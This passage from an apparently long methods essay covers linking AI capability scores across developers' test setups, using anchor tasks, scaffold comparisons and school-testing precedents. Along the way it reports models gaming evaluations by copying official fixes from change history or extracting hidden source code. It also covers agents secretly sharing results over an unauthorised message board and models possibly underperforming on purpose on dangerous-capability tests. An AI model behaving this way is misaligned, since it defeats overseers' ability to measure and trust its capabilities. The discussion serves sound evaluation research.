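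Some other pairs are further apart. Zhang and colleagues list Grok 4 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and at 72–75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI. Morph (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% as reported by its developer and at 41.0% at Scale. Both gaps favour the developer by about 0.6 logits or more. The developer's score isn't always higher, though, as CAIS's score for Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points above Anthropic's.

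### Dividing one gap into parts

CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, which raised the model's score from 50.5% to 54.7%. OpenAI reported 57.7%. If OpenAI used Codex too, the scaffold accounts for 4.2 of the 7.2 points between CAIS's standard result and OpenAI's, and everything else, including luck, accounts for the other 3. On the same assumption, the scaffold accounts for 12.4 points and everything else for 3.7 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. For GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three, the figures are 14.7 and 0.3.

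Test setups can also differ in whether agents have access to the solutions. CAIS hid each project's change history and blocked GitHub to stop agents copying the official fix. Morph cites a bug report in which Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, exploited the change history on 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro problems.

Other faults lower scores. Another user reported that Scale's scoring software, when run on a local machine, could stop waiting after 60 seconds and record a failure without an error message. Correct solutions would then be marked as failures whenever a project's own tests took longer than that. An operator with both faults could publish a score that looks normal.

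### The same two models in opposite order

GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points when Scale ran them, but Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 points when CAIS did. Each organization ran both models in a single scaffold, which should make the two models comparable.

The 13.4-point swing is more than three standard errors, even if Scale's wide margins apply to all four scores. Copied solutions don't obviously explain it either. If Scale's version of mini-swe-agent exposed the change history, Opus 4.6 should have benefited, yet it scored lower at Scale than at CAIS. GPT-5.4 might have copied more, but nobody has published evidence of that.

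Both Claude models scored about 5 points higher in CAIS's setting than in Scale's, while GPT-5.4 scored 8.6 points lower. This looks like the interaction between model and setting described earlier, and it fits CAIS's finding that GPT models do better in Codex than in Terminus-2. Even if A's and B's models both ran the ten anchors in one neutral scaffold, the choice of scaffold could determine which looked more capable.

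### Three institutes and a school maths test

Government institutes have compared their methods more openly than companies have. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in October and November 2024 in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks.

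On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to token limits and to how the software extracted answers from the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

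The correction is about 1 logit, although the model, problems and prompt style had not changed. On ten anchors at this success rate, it would have changed the score by about 0.6 of a task, so nobody would have noticed it. The institutes found the cause because they could see one another's code and logs, which rival developers might not want to share.

The institutes' results disagreed in a different way on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. They scored the model on F1, which combines precision and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100.

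| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |

Debugging can't remove these gaps, because none of the prompts was wrong. The US institute had put more work into its prompt and changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so its lead over the UK could come from either or both. The network suggests reporting the spread of results across several prompting strategies, which at least shows how much the results depend on the choice of strategy.

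### Cyber tasks from a common baseline

Two bodies can test the same model jointly without producing results for shared tasks. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, they described separate methods for their software evaluations.

The later exercise on Cybench and Intercode is the closest record for dangerous capabilities. Seah and colleagues document the common baseline well and report the average success rate over the ten attempts at each task. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model scored 10.5% on Cybench. But they don't give separate scores for the three institutes that ran the tests, so readers can't tell how closely three teams' results agree when the teams follow the same instructions.

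A Cybench score from a company's safety report is comparable with that 10.5% only if the company ran the same tasks and counted attempts the same way. Leaving out five tasks that the model never solves would raise the score to 12%. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds can raise a score far more. On Intercode, the weaker model averaged 57% in the corresponding runs. If it succeeded about half the time on the 45 tasks where its results were mixed, it would solve roughly 85% of all 79 tasks at least once.

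The exercise also revealed faults in the shared tasks. The instructions for one Intercode task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task the agent had to download a file, but the test machine could not resolve the web address. Both models failed that task on all ten attempts, although the file was available in an ordinary browser.

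A shared fault may not affect two models equally. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machine in 40% of the weaker model's failures and 13% of the stronger model's. The search was crude because it counted any mention of a timeout, and the tasks could still be solved in other ways. But a faulty anchor task could widen the gap between two models' scores if only one of them worked around the fault.

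Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affected the two models differently. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, the stronger model's average score on Intercode fell by 39% in relative terms, while the weaker model was much less sensitive. (The report's closing recommendations swap the two models, but its detailed results consistently show that the stronger model was more sensitive.) The weaker model had limits on which words it could sample, and Seah and colleagues suspect that these made it less sensitive. Two operators could therefore report the same temperature but use different sampling settings.

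### How to count cheating

Evaluators can isolate the effect of scoring rules by applying different rules to the same runs afterwards. METR (2026) did this when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

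| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three use the same model, tasks, scaffold and budget. METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

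Each rule for scoring cheating can mislead. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts makes the model look better than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, because this removes its likely failures.

Suppose a model solves five of ten anchor tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails three. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 63% if the evaluator discards those two tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success. The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.85 logits. Agreeing on a rule would remove this difference only if both developers looked for cheating equally carefully. METR also believes that the wording of scaffold prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the same model could cheat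 more in one suite than in the other.

Scoring is harder still when it requires judgement. In another part of the joint exercise, institutes tested whether agents handled fraud and sensitive information safely, and Seah and colleagues compared people's verdicts with those of two judge models. In Farsi, the judges disagreed with people on 22% and 27% of cases. In Hindi, one judge disagreed on 52% of sensitive-information cases. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the institutes of Singapore and South Korea, note in a follow-up that these disagreements may reflect different opinions about a task and its context. A hidden flag avoids most of this problem because the scoring software only has to compare two strings, but a match doesn't show how the model obtained the flag.

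### Agents that were not isolated

Comparisons between operators usually assume that each run is separate from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, all supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

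Contact between runs can make repeated attempts much less informative. Suppose an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at one task and the results have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, beyond what the task's difficulty explains. For estimating the success rate, they are worth only as much as this number of independent attempts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between attempts is 0.1, ten attempts give about as much information as five independent ones. If it is 0.5, they give less than two independent attempts would. In the extreme case, one agent finds the flag and posts it, the other nine copy it, and the evaluator records ten successes for a task the model solved once.

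If this happened in B's suite but not in A's, the anchor tasks would be easier in B's, even if both developers had started every task in a fresh context. The incident means that a developer's claim that its runs were isolated needs support from network and file logs. One incident doesn't show that such contact is common, though, and a typical suite runs far fewer agents at once.

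## Ways to embed anchors so that setting effects can be measured or removed

Published scores are rarely detailed enough to separate the effects of model, scaffold, budget and scoring. An evaluator who plans the anchor runs in advance can add runs that separate some of these effects. The closest precedent for such planning comes from American schools.

### National questions in state tests

In the 1990s each American state had its own school tests. Policy makers wanted to compare scores across the country, but many people thought children already sat too many exams. Congress asked whether states could insert some questions from NAEP or another national test into their own tests. *Embedding Questions* (National Research Council, 1999) gives a committee's answer for 4th-grade reading and 8th-grade mathematics. Achieve, an independent policy organisation, had been working on a similar scheme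 but abandoned it after considering the practical difficulties.

The committee distinguished two methods. In *physical embedding*, a state prints the national questions in its own test booklets, either as a separate section or scattered among its own questions. In *conceptual embedding*, students answer the national questions separately but at about the same time, which reduces context effects. The committee then examined three scenarios:

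- *Double duty.* Students take a national test on its own, and the state reuses some or all of its questions, together with its own, to calculate a state score.
- *NAEP blocks.* The state inserts blocks of NAEP questions, chosen to represent the full assessment to some degree, into its booklets.
- *Item bank.* State educators choose questions from a national collection and put them in their tests.

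The committee rejected partial embedding for producing national scores for individual students when the tests or testing conditions differed substantially. Such scores would probably be imprecise and biased, and the bias would vary between groups of students. The committee accepted giving a complete national test separately, under the same standard conditions in every state. It also found that embedding looked efficient but was often burdensome in practice and could compromise test security.

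The committee had little time to consider average scores for schools, districts or states, and reached no conclusion about them. Averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a difference in testing conditions that affects everyone in a state. The National Research Council tentatively suggested that embedding might show whether a state's standards were about as hard as national ones, which it considered a less demanding use.

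For this purpose a developer resembles a state more than a student, because one setting affects all its results. The committee's uncertainty about group scores is therefore more relevant to the ten-task scheme than its firm rejection of individual scores. The committee's tentative suggestion also resembles one use of anchors, judging how hard each developer's private tasks are.

Some of the committee's objections depend on testing people:

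| Difference or problem | Does it apply to AI models? |
|---|---|
| States test at different times of year | No, if each developer tests a fixed version of its model |
| Extra questions take up students' time | No, extra tasks cost only computation and staff time |
| States exclude different students or give them different help | Partly, since one developer may test a version that refuses fewer requests |
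| Students try less hard when a test doesn't count | Only if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour |
| States follow different procedures | Yes, through scaffolds, tools, budgets and scoring |
| A few questions don't represent the whole test | Yes, ten tasks can't cover all of cyber security |
| Teachers coach students, or questions leak | Yes, through tuning or training on the tasks |

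The committee thought that states could easily fix differences in timing, but that differences in motivation, use and security might be insurmountable. It considered partial embedding only because a complete second test would save no time. Testing a model takes no class time, so developers can use the solution that the committee accepted, a complete common test under standard conditions.

### Five designs and their costs

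The table compares five ways to run the anchors. It assumes two developers, ten anchors and ten attempts per anchor in each setting, except where it gives other numbers.

| Design | What it can identify | Runs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block with its own scaffold | The gap between the models in that scaffold | 200 | Difficulty of the private tasks, results in other scaffolds |
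| Each anchor in the developer's setting and a reference setting | Also what each developer's setting adds for its own model | 400 | Whether that gain would carry over to the other model |
| Every model in every developer's setting | Model, setting and interaction | 400 | Which part of a setting matters |
| Rotated positions and neighbours | Position and context effects within a suite | 200, plus reruns of neighbouring tasks | Effects of scaffold and effort |
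| Three common models on both private suites | The difference between the suites for those models | 600, with one attempt per task | Whether stronger models would show the same difference |

These designs would cost between $2,000 and $6,000, excluding the neighbouring tasks, if each run cost $10, the average on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. Getting access to models, scaffolds and tasks is likely to be harder than paying for the runs.

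### A fixed block with its own scaffold and budget

NAEP keeps its questions in fixed blocks, so a question keeps its immediate neighbours even when the block moves to another booklet. Allen, Carlson and colleagues explain why in *Scaling Procedures*, a chapter of the technical report on the 1998 assessment. NAEP's formulas assume that a question's position, its neighbours and the timing make no difference, although such effects "are certainly present in any application". After the 1986 anomaly, NAEP's analysts treated a difficulty estimate as valid only for the arrangement in which they had measured it.

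The third party could likewise fix the arrangement by supplying the ten tasks as a package, together with a scaffold, machine images, instructions, a token limit and scoring software. Each developer would connect its model to the package and change nothing else. The reference setting's shift $s$ would then be the same for both models and cancel:

$$L_B - L_A = (\theta_B - \theta_A) + (\gamma_{B,\text{ref}} - \gamma_{A,\text{ref}})$$

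Using a reference scaffold does not remove the interaction terms $\gamma$, because the scaffold may suit one model better than another. Two neutral operators ranked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opposite orders on SWE-bench Pro, so how well the scaffold suits each model could decide which one appears to lead. Supplying three quite different scaffolds would show whether the order depends on the scaffold, but it would triple the number of runs.

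A separate block also gives a poor estimate of the private tasks' difficulty, because those tasks still run in the developer's own setting. If B's scaffold adds 0.8 logits more than the reference scaffold on every task, B's private tasks will look 0.8 logits easier than they are.

Another drawback is that a model may recognise a separate block as an outside test. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) describes a study that linked the US armed forces' entrance test to NAEP. The link gave recruits a much lower standing than the entrance test's own norms did, and the researchers suspected that the recruits hadn't tried hard because the results had no consequences for them. A model might underperform because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities does have consequences. The third party could check by running the same anchors in the same scaffold, once as a labelled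 block and once mixed with the developer's tasks. A difference larger than rerun noise would mean separate presentation matters.

### Each anchor in two settings

In a paired design, each developer runs the anchors in its own setting and again in the reference setting. Suppose the running example gives these results:

| | Reference setting | Own setting | Gain from own setting |
|---|---|---|---|
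| A's model | 25% (−1.10 logits) | 30% (−0.85) | 0.25 |
| B's model | 40% (−0.41 logits) | 60% (0.41) | 0.81 |

B's complete system leads A's by 1.25 logits. B's model leads by 0.69 in the reference setting, and the other 0.56 is the difference between the two systems' gains over that setting. The results don't show whether B's scaffold would help A's model as much as it helps B's.

The paired design also helps when a plain reference scaffold understates what a model can do. The better of the two results is more useful for a safety threshold, and here both models do better in their own developers' settings. If a model did clearly better in the plain scaffold, that would show that its developer had not elicited its best performance.

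Running the private tasks in both settings as well would show how much more the developer's setting helps on them than on the anchors. Suppose B's own setting adds 0.8 logits on the anchors and 1.3 on B's private tasks. Linking through the anchors would then make the private tasks look 0.5 logits easier than they would in the reference setting, and an analyst could correct this by adding 0.5 to their estimated difficulty. B could keep the tasks private because it would only have to publish success rates.

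This correction needs many runs. With ten attempts at each anchor and one at each of B's 120 private tasks in each setting, the 0.5 estimate would have a standard error of about 0.4 logits. Forty attempts at each anchor and ten at each private task would reduce the standard error to just under 0.2, but would take 3,200 runs and cost about $32,000.

### Every model in every setting

A crossed design also runs A's model in B's setting and B's model in A's setting. In the table below, the 30% and 60% rates come from the running example, and the other two are invented.

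| | A's setting | B's setting | Gain from B's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 30% (−0.85 logits) | 35% (−0.62) | 0.23 |
| B's model | 40% (−0.41 logits) | 60% (0.41) | 0.81 |
| Lead of B's model | 0.44 | 1.02 | |

Let $L_{mk}$ be the log-odds of success for model $m$ in setting $k$. The average difference between the models ($M$), the average difference between the settings ($S$) and the interaction ($I$) are

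$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{BA} - L_{AA}) + (L_{BB} - L_{AB})\big] = 0.73$$

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{AB} - L_{AA}) + (L_{BB} - L_{BA})\big] = 0.52$$

$$I = (L_{BB} - L_{BA}) - (L_{AB} - L_{AA}) = 0.58$$

The first two add up to the original gap of 1.25 logits, so in this example a little over half of the gap comes from the models. The interaction means that B's setting helps B's model by 0.58 logits more than it helps A's. That might be because A, B or both trained their own models with their own scaffolds. B's model leads in both settings, which is a firmer conclusion than any single figure for its lead.

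With ten attempts at each of the ten anchors, $M$ and $S$ have standard errors of about 0.2 logits. The interaction $I$ has a standard error of about 0.4, so it could easily be due to chance. Measuring it as precisely as $M$ and $S$ would take about four times as many attempts.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies a similar breakdown to prompts in different languages. It uses separate terms for a model's general safety, its extra weakness in one language, a prompt's basic difficulty, the language's general difficulty and the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in that language. Estimating these terms requires some prompts that are equally difficult in every language. Otherwise an analyst could attribute the same results either to the language in general or to the individual prompts.

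The crossed design has the same limitation. If B's setting makes all ten anchors easier, the developers can't tell from the table whether it makes cyber tasks easier in general or only these ten. They would have to run other tasks in both settings to find out.

The main obstacle to a full crossing is that competing developers would have to share their models or scaffolds. A released model is usually available through a public interface, but that version may refuse cyber tasks that the developer's internal version would attempt. A trusted third party could host both models and both scaffolds, though each developer would have to hand over valuable software. With five developers, a full crossing also needs 25 combinations of model and setting, compared with ten for the paired design.

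### Rotated positions and neighbours

If every anchor starts in a fresh context with its own machine and budget, there is no reason to rotate the tasks. Rotation is useful when tasks share a session, files or a budget. Suppose one session contains the web-server anchor P and three private tasks, Q, R and S. Four orders are enough to put every task in every place once and to have it directly follow each of the others once:

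| Session | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

These four sessions spread the effects of position and preceding task evenly, but don't fully separate them. P comes second only after S and third only after R, so the evaluator needs further sets of orders to tell the two effects apart. Large testing programmes also have to compromise. In 1998, NAEP fully balanced block positions and pairings in civics, but only partly in reading and writing.

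Rotation also can't give an anchor the same neighbours in A's and B's suites, because their private tasks differ. The anchor's success rate averaged over all orders in A's suite may therefore differ from the same average in B's. Running each anchor alone as well would measure that difference, but isolating the anchors in the first place would usually be simpler.

### Linking through common models

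NAEP's analysts prefer common-population linking to common-item linking when equivalent random samples are available. Allen and colleagues explain that common-item linking assumes a question measures exactly the same thing in both groups, even if the context or procedure differs. Common-population linking, the method of the 1988 experiment, doesn't need that assumption. NAEP's documents sometimes use these terms inconsistently. The 1998 report calls its joint analysis of the 1994 and 1998 reading results common-population linking, while NAEP's current documentation calls that procedure common-item linking.

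NAEP used both methods when it moved its mathematics and reading assessments from paper to digital devices in 2017. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency responsible for NAEP, describes the steps in *Scale Linking and Transformation to the Reporting Metric*. NAEP first linked the 2015 and 2017 paper results through questions that appeared in both years. It then linked the 2017 paper and digital results through random samples of students from the same schools. It relied on common questions where the setting stayed much the same and on equivalent people where the setting changed. Two developers' suites differ in setting, so this precedent favours linking them through common models.

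AI evaluators can run the same model on both suites, so they don't need equivalent samples of test-takers. Li and colleagues note that having every test-taker answer every question is rarely feasible with people but is feasible with models. If the models run on both suites have open weights, each developer can run them on its own premises without showing the other its private tasks, its scaffold or its own model.

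The developers should run these models on the anchors too. With the same model and tasks in both settings, any difference beyond rerun noise would come from the settings. In the running example, judging by the anchors, B's private tasks are 2.06 logits harder than A's. If B's setting had made only the anchors easier, by 0.5 logits, the common models would do only 1.56 logits worse on B's private tasks than on A's. If the two estimates disagreed like this, the analyst would know not to trust the anchors alone.

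A link based on one group may not hold for another. *Uncommon Measures* describes an attempt to link the California Achievement Test to NAEP by matching score distributions in four states. The same score on the California test corresponded to 254, 260, 268 or 274 on NAEP, depending on the state. The highest and lowest differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, probably because the states differed in their students and testing conditions. In another study, separate links for boys and girls agreed at high scores but differed by about 10 NAEP points at low ones.

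Weak open models may give a misleading link for the strongest private models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* keeps an item in its difficulty scale only if at least one model in a reference panel solves it between 20% and 80% of the time, and warns that the scale may be inaccurate for models outside the panel's range. If every common model fails B's hardest private tasks, the link gives almost no information about how hard those tasks are for B's own model. An evaluator can test the link by calculating it separately for stronger and weaker models, or for models from different companies.

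A handful of common models is also too few to fit a complicated statistical model reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated how sharply each safety question separated strong models from weak ones, first with half of their models and then with the other half. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest first estimates kept only 28% of that sharpness in the second. Constraining extreme estimates statistically raised this to 68%. With three common models, it is safer to compare average log-odds and report each model's difference separately.

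Developers also have little incentive to elicit the best performance from someone else's model. If B runs the common models carelessly on its private tasks, those tasks will look harder than they are, and B's own score will look more impressive. Using a fixed scaffold and budget for these runs would reduce this risk, but the runs would no longer measure the effect of B's own setting.

### An anchor test after the main tests

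Marengo, Miceli and colleagues (2018) linked three exams that had no questions in common by giving an anchor test afterwards, as described in *Placing Multiple Tests on a Common Scale Using a Post-test Anchor Design*. The exams were the 2010, 2011 and 2012 versions of Italy's national 8th-grade mathematics exam, which contributed to students' final marks. The testing institute published all the questions after each use. For the anchor test, the researchers gave 31 questions from the three exams to a new group of 832 students. The exams varied little in average difficulty.

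The new students may have been less motivated, since this test had no consequences for them, and they weren't a random sample. Some could also have seen the published questions, although a question's year of publication made no detectable difference to its shift in difficulty. The researchers used four versions of the anchor test with different question orders. A question became about 0.01 logits harder for each place it moved towards the end, or 0.30 logits over 30 places. Compared with a random order, the 31 questions were on average 0.19 logits harder when the hard ones came first and 0.24 logits harder when they came in the middle.

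A similar design would let AI developers keep their tasks secret until they had finished using them. After an evaluation, two developers could each retire ten private tasks and give them to a third party, which would run all twenty on the same models in the same setting. The third party could also test the original models if the developers had preserved them, whereas the Italian researchers had to use different students. But the retired tasks might not represent the rest of each suite, especially if the developers chose them after seeing the results. The third party could avoid this by picking the tasks at random.

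### Checking for anchors that behave differently

Even a good design can include an anchor with a broken download or an unusual advantage in one setting. Testing organisations look for such questions by comparing people of similar overall ability in different groups, which requires many test-takers. NAEP's 1998 procedure compared students with the same total score. It flagged a question as strongly different if the gap between groups exceeded 1.5 units on the procedure's own scale (about 0.64 logits) and was significantly greater than 1 unit. Analysts then removed these questions from the total scores and repeated the comparison, because bad questions can distort the measure of ability used to detect them. A committee then judged whether each difference was unfair or was part of what the test was meant to measure.

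*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies a similar check to language models. It aligns the difficulty scales using the quarter of questions whose ranking varied least between languages, then tests each of the remaining questions for an unusual shift, limiting the expected share of false alarms to 5%. With ten anchors, the most stable quarter would be only two or three tasks, and an unstable task could easily look stable by chance.

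The comparison of A and B has only two systems, so the analyst needs repeated attempts in place of many test-takers. Suppose one anchor becomes 1 logit easier relative to the other nine when B's model moves from the reference setting to B's own setting. Near a success rate of 50%, an 80% chance of detecting this shift would require about 70 attempts per anchor in each setting. That is 1,400 runs for one model, or about $14,000. With ten attempts per anchor, only much larger shifts would be detectable.

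Using the same model in both settings also avoids mistaking a model's fit with a particular task for a setting effect. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each model and question a position on a map, so that a model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than its overall ability would suggest. If B's model does unusually well on one anchor compared with A's, the task may suit that model. A score difference points to the setting only when the model is the same in both.

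An odd pattern within one model's results can also be a warning. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to behave as cautiously as possible on some safety questions but not others. They detected at least 80% of these cases by looking for improbable combinations of answers, using a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal models. A model that underperforms equally on every anchor produces no odd pattern, so detecting the underperformance requires an earlier result from the same model.

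Dropping every odd anchor can make a comparison look more precise than it is. Marengo and colleagues flagged 9 of their 31 questions and excluded them from the link. They estimated the remaining error from the spread of the difficulty shifts, $\sigma$, and the number of linking questions, $n$:

$$\text{linking error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the 2012 exam, this gives an error of about 0.06 logits with the eight questions they kept. Applying it to the published shifts of all fourteen questions gives about 0.10. The smaller figure is fair if the six dropped questions had real defects, and the larger is fair if they were just the extremes of ordinary variation.

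When a question behaves very differently in two years, NAEP's analysts usually treat it as two separate questions, one for each year, instead of dropping it. It still counts towards each year's results but no longer links them. An analyst could do the same with an anchor that broke in B's suite. Whichever rule the developers choose, they should agree on it before seeing the results and publish the comparison with and without the affected anchors. Otherwise, each developer would have a reason to blame its own model's failures on defects in the anchors.

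### What a report on anchor results should disclose

Some differences will remain whatever the design, so readers need to know the setting. A useful report would include at least the following:

- *Model:* the exact version, any fine-tuning for the test and whether the model could refuse tasks.
- *Scaffold:* its version, standing instructions, tools, network access, context management and stopping rules.
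- *Budget:* the limits on tokens, time and money per attempt, and the tokens used by each success.
- *Attempts:* their number, the outcome of each one and the rule for combining them.
- *Surroundings:* the order of tasks, and any session, files, machine or budget that they shared.
- *Tuning:* how long the developer tuned the system, on which tasks, and what it changed after seeing an anchor fail.
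- *Exceptions:* separate counts of refusals, unreadable answers, software faults and suspected cheating.

The report should also distinguish failed tasks from tasks the model never started. NAEP treats unanswered questions at the end of a block as if the student had never received them, but if a student skips a multiple-choice question earlier in the block, it gives the credit that a random guess would earn on average. Suppose a model solves three anchors, fails four and runs out of a shared budget before starting the other three. Its success rate is 30% if the unstarted tasks count as failures and 43% if they are left out, a difference of 0.56 logits. Leaving out unstarted tasks favours a system that uses too much of the budget on early tasks.

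Publishing all of this could reveal trade secrets or details of the secret tasks. The developers could instead give the third party the complete logs and publish only the main settings and the results for each anchor under a neutral label. The third party could then compare the logs, as the three government institutes did with their school maths results, and rescore both developers' runs with the same rules.
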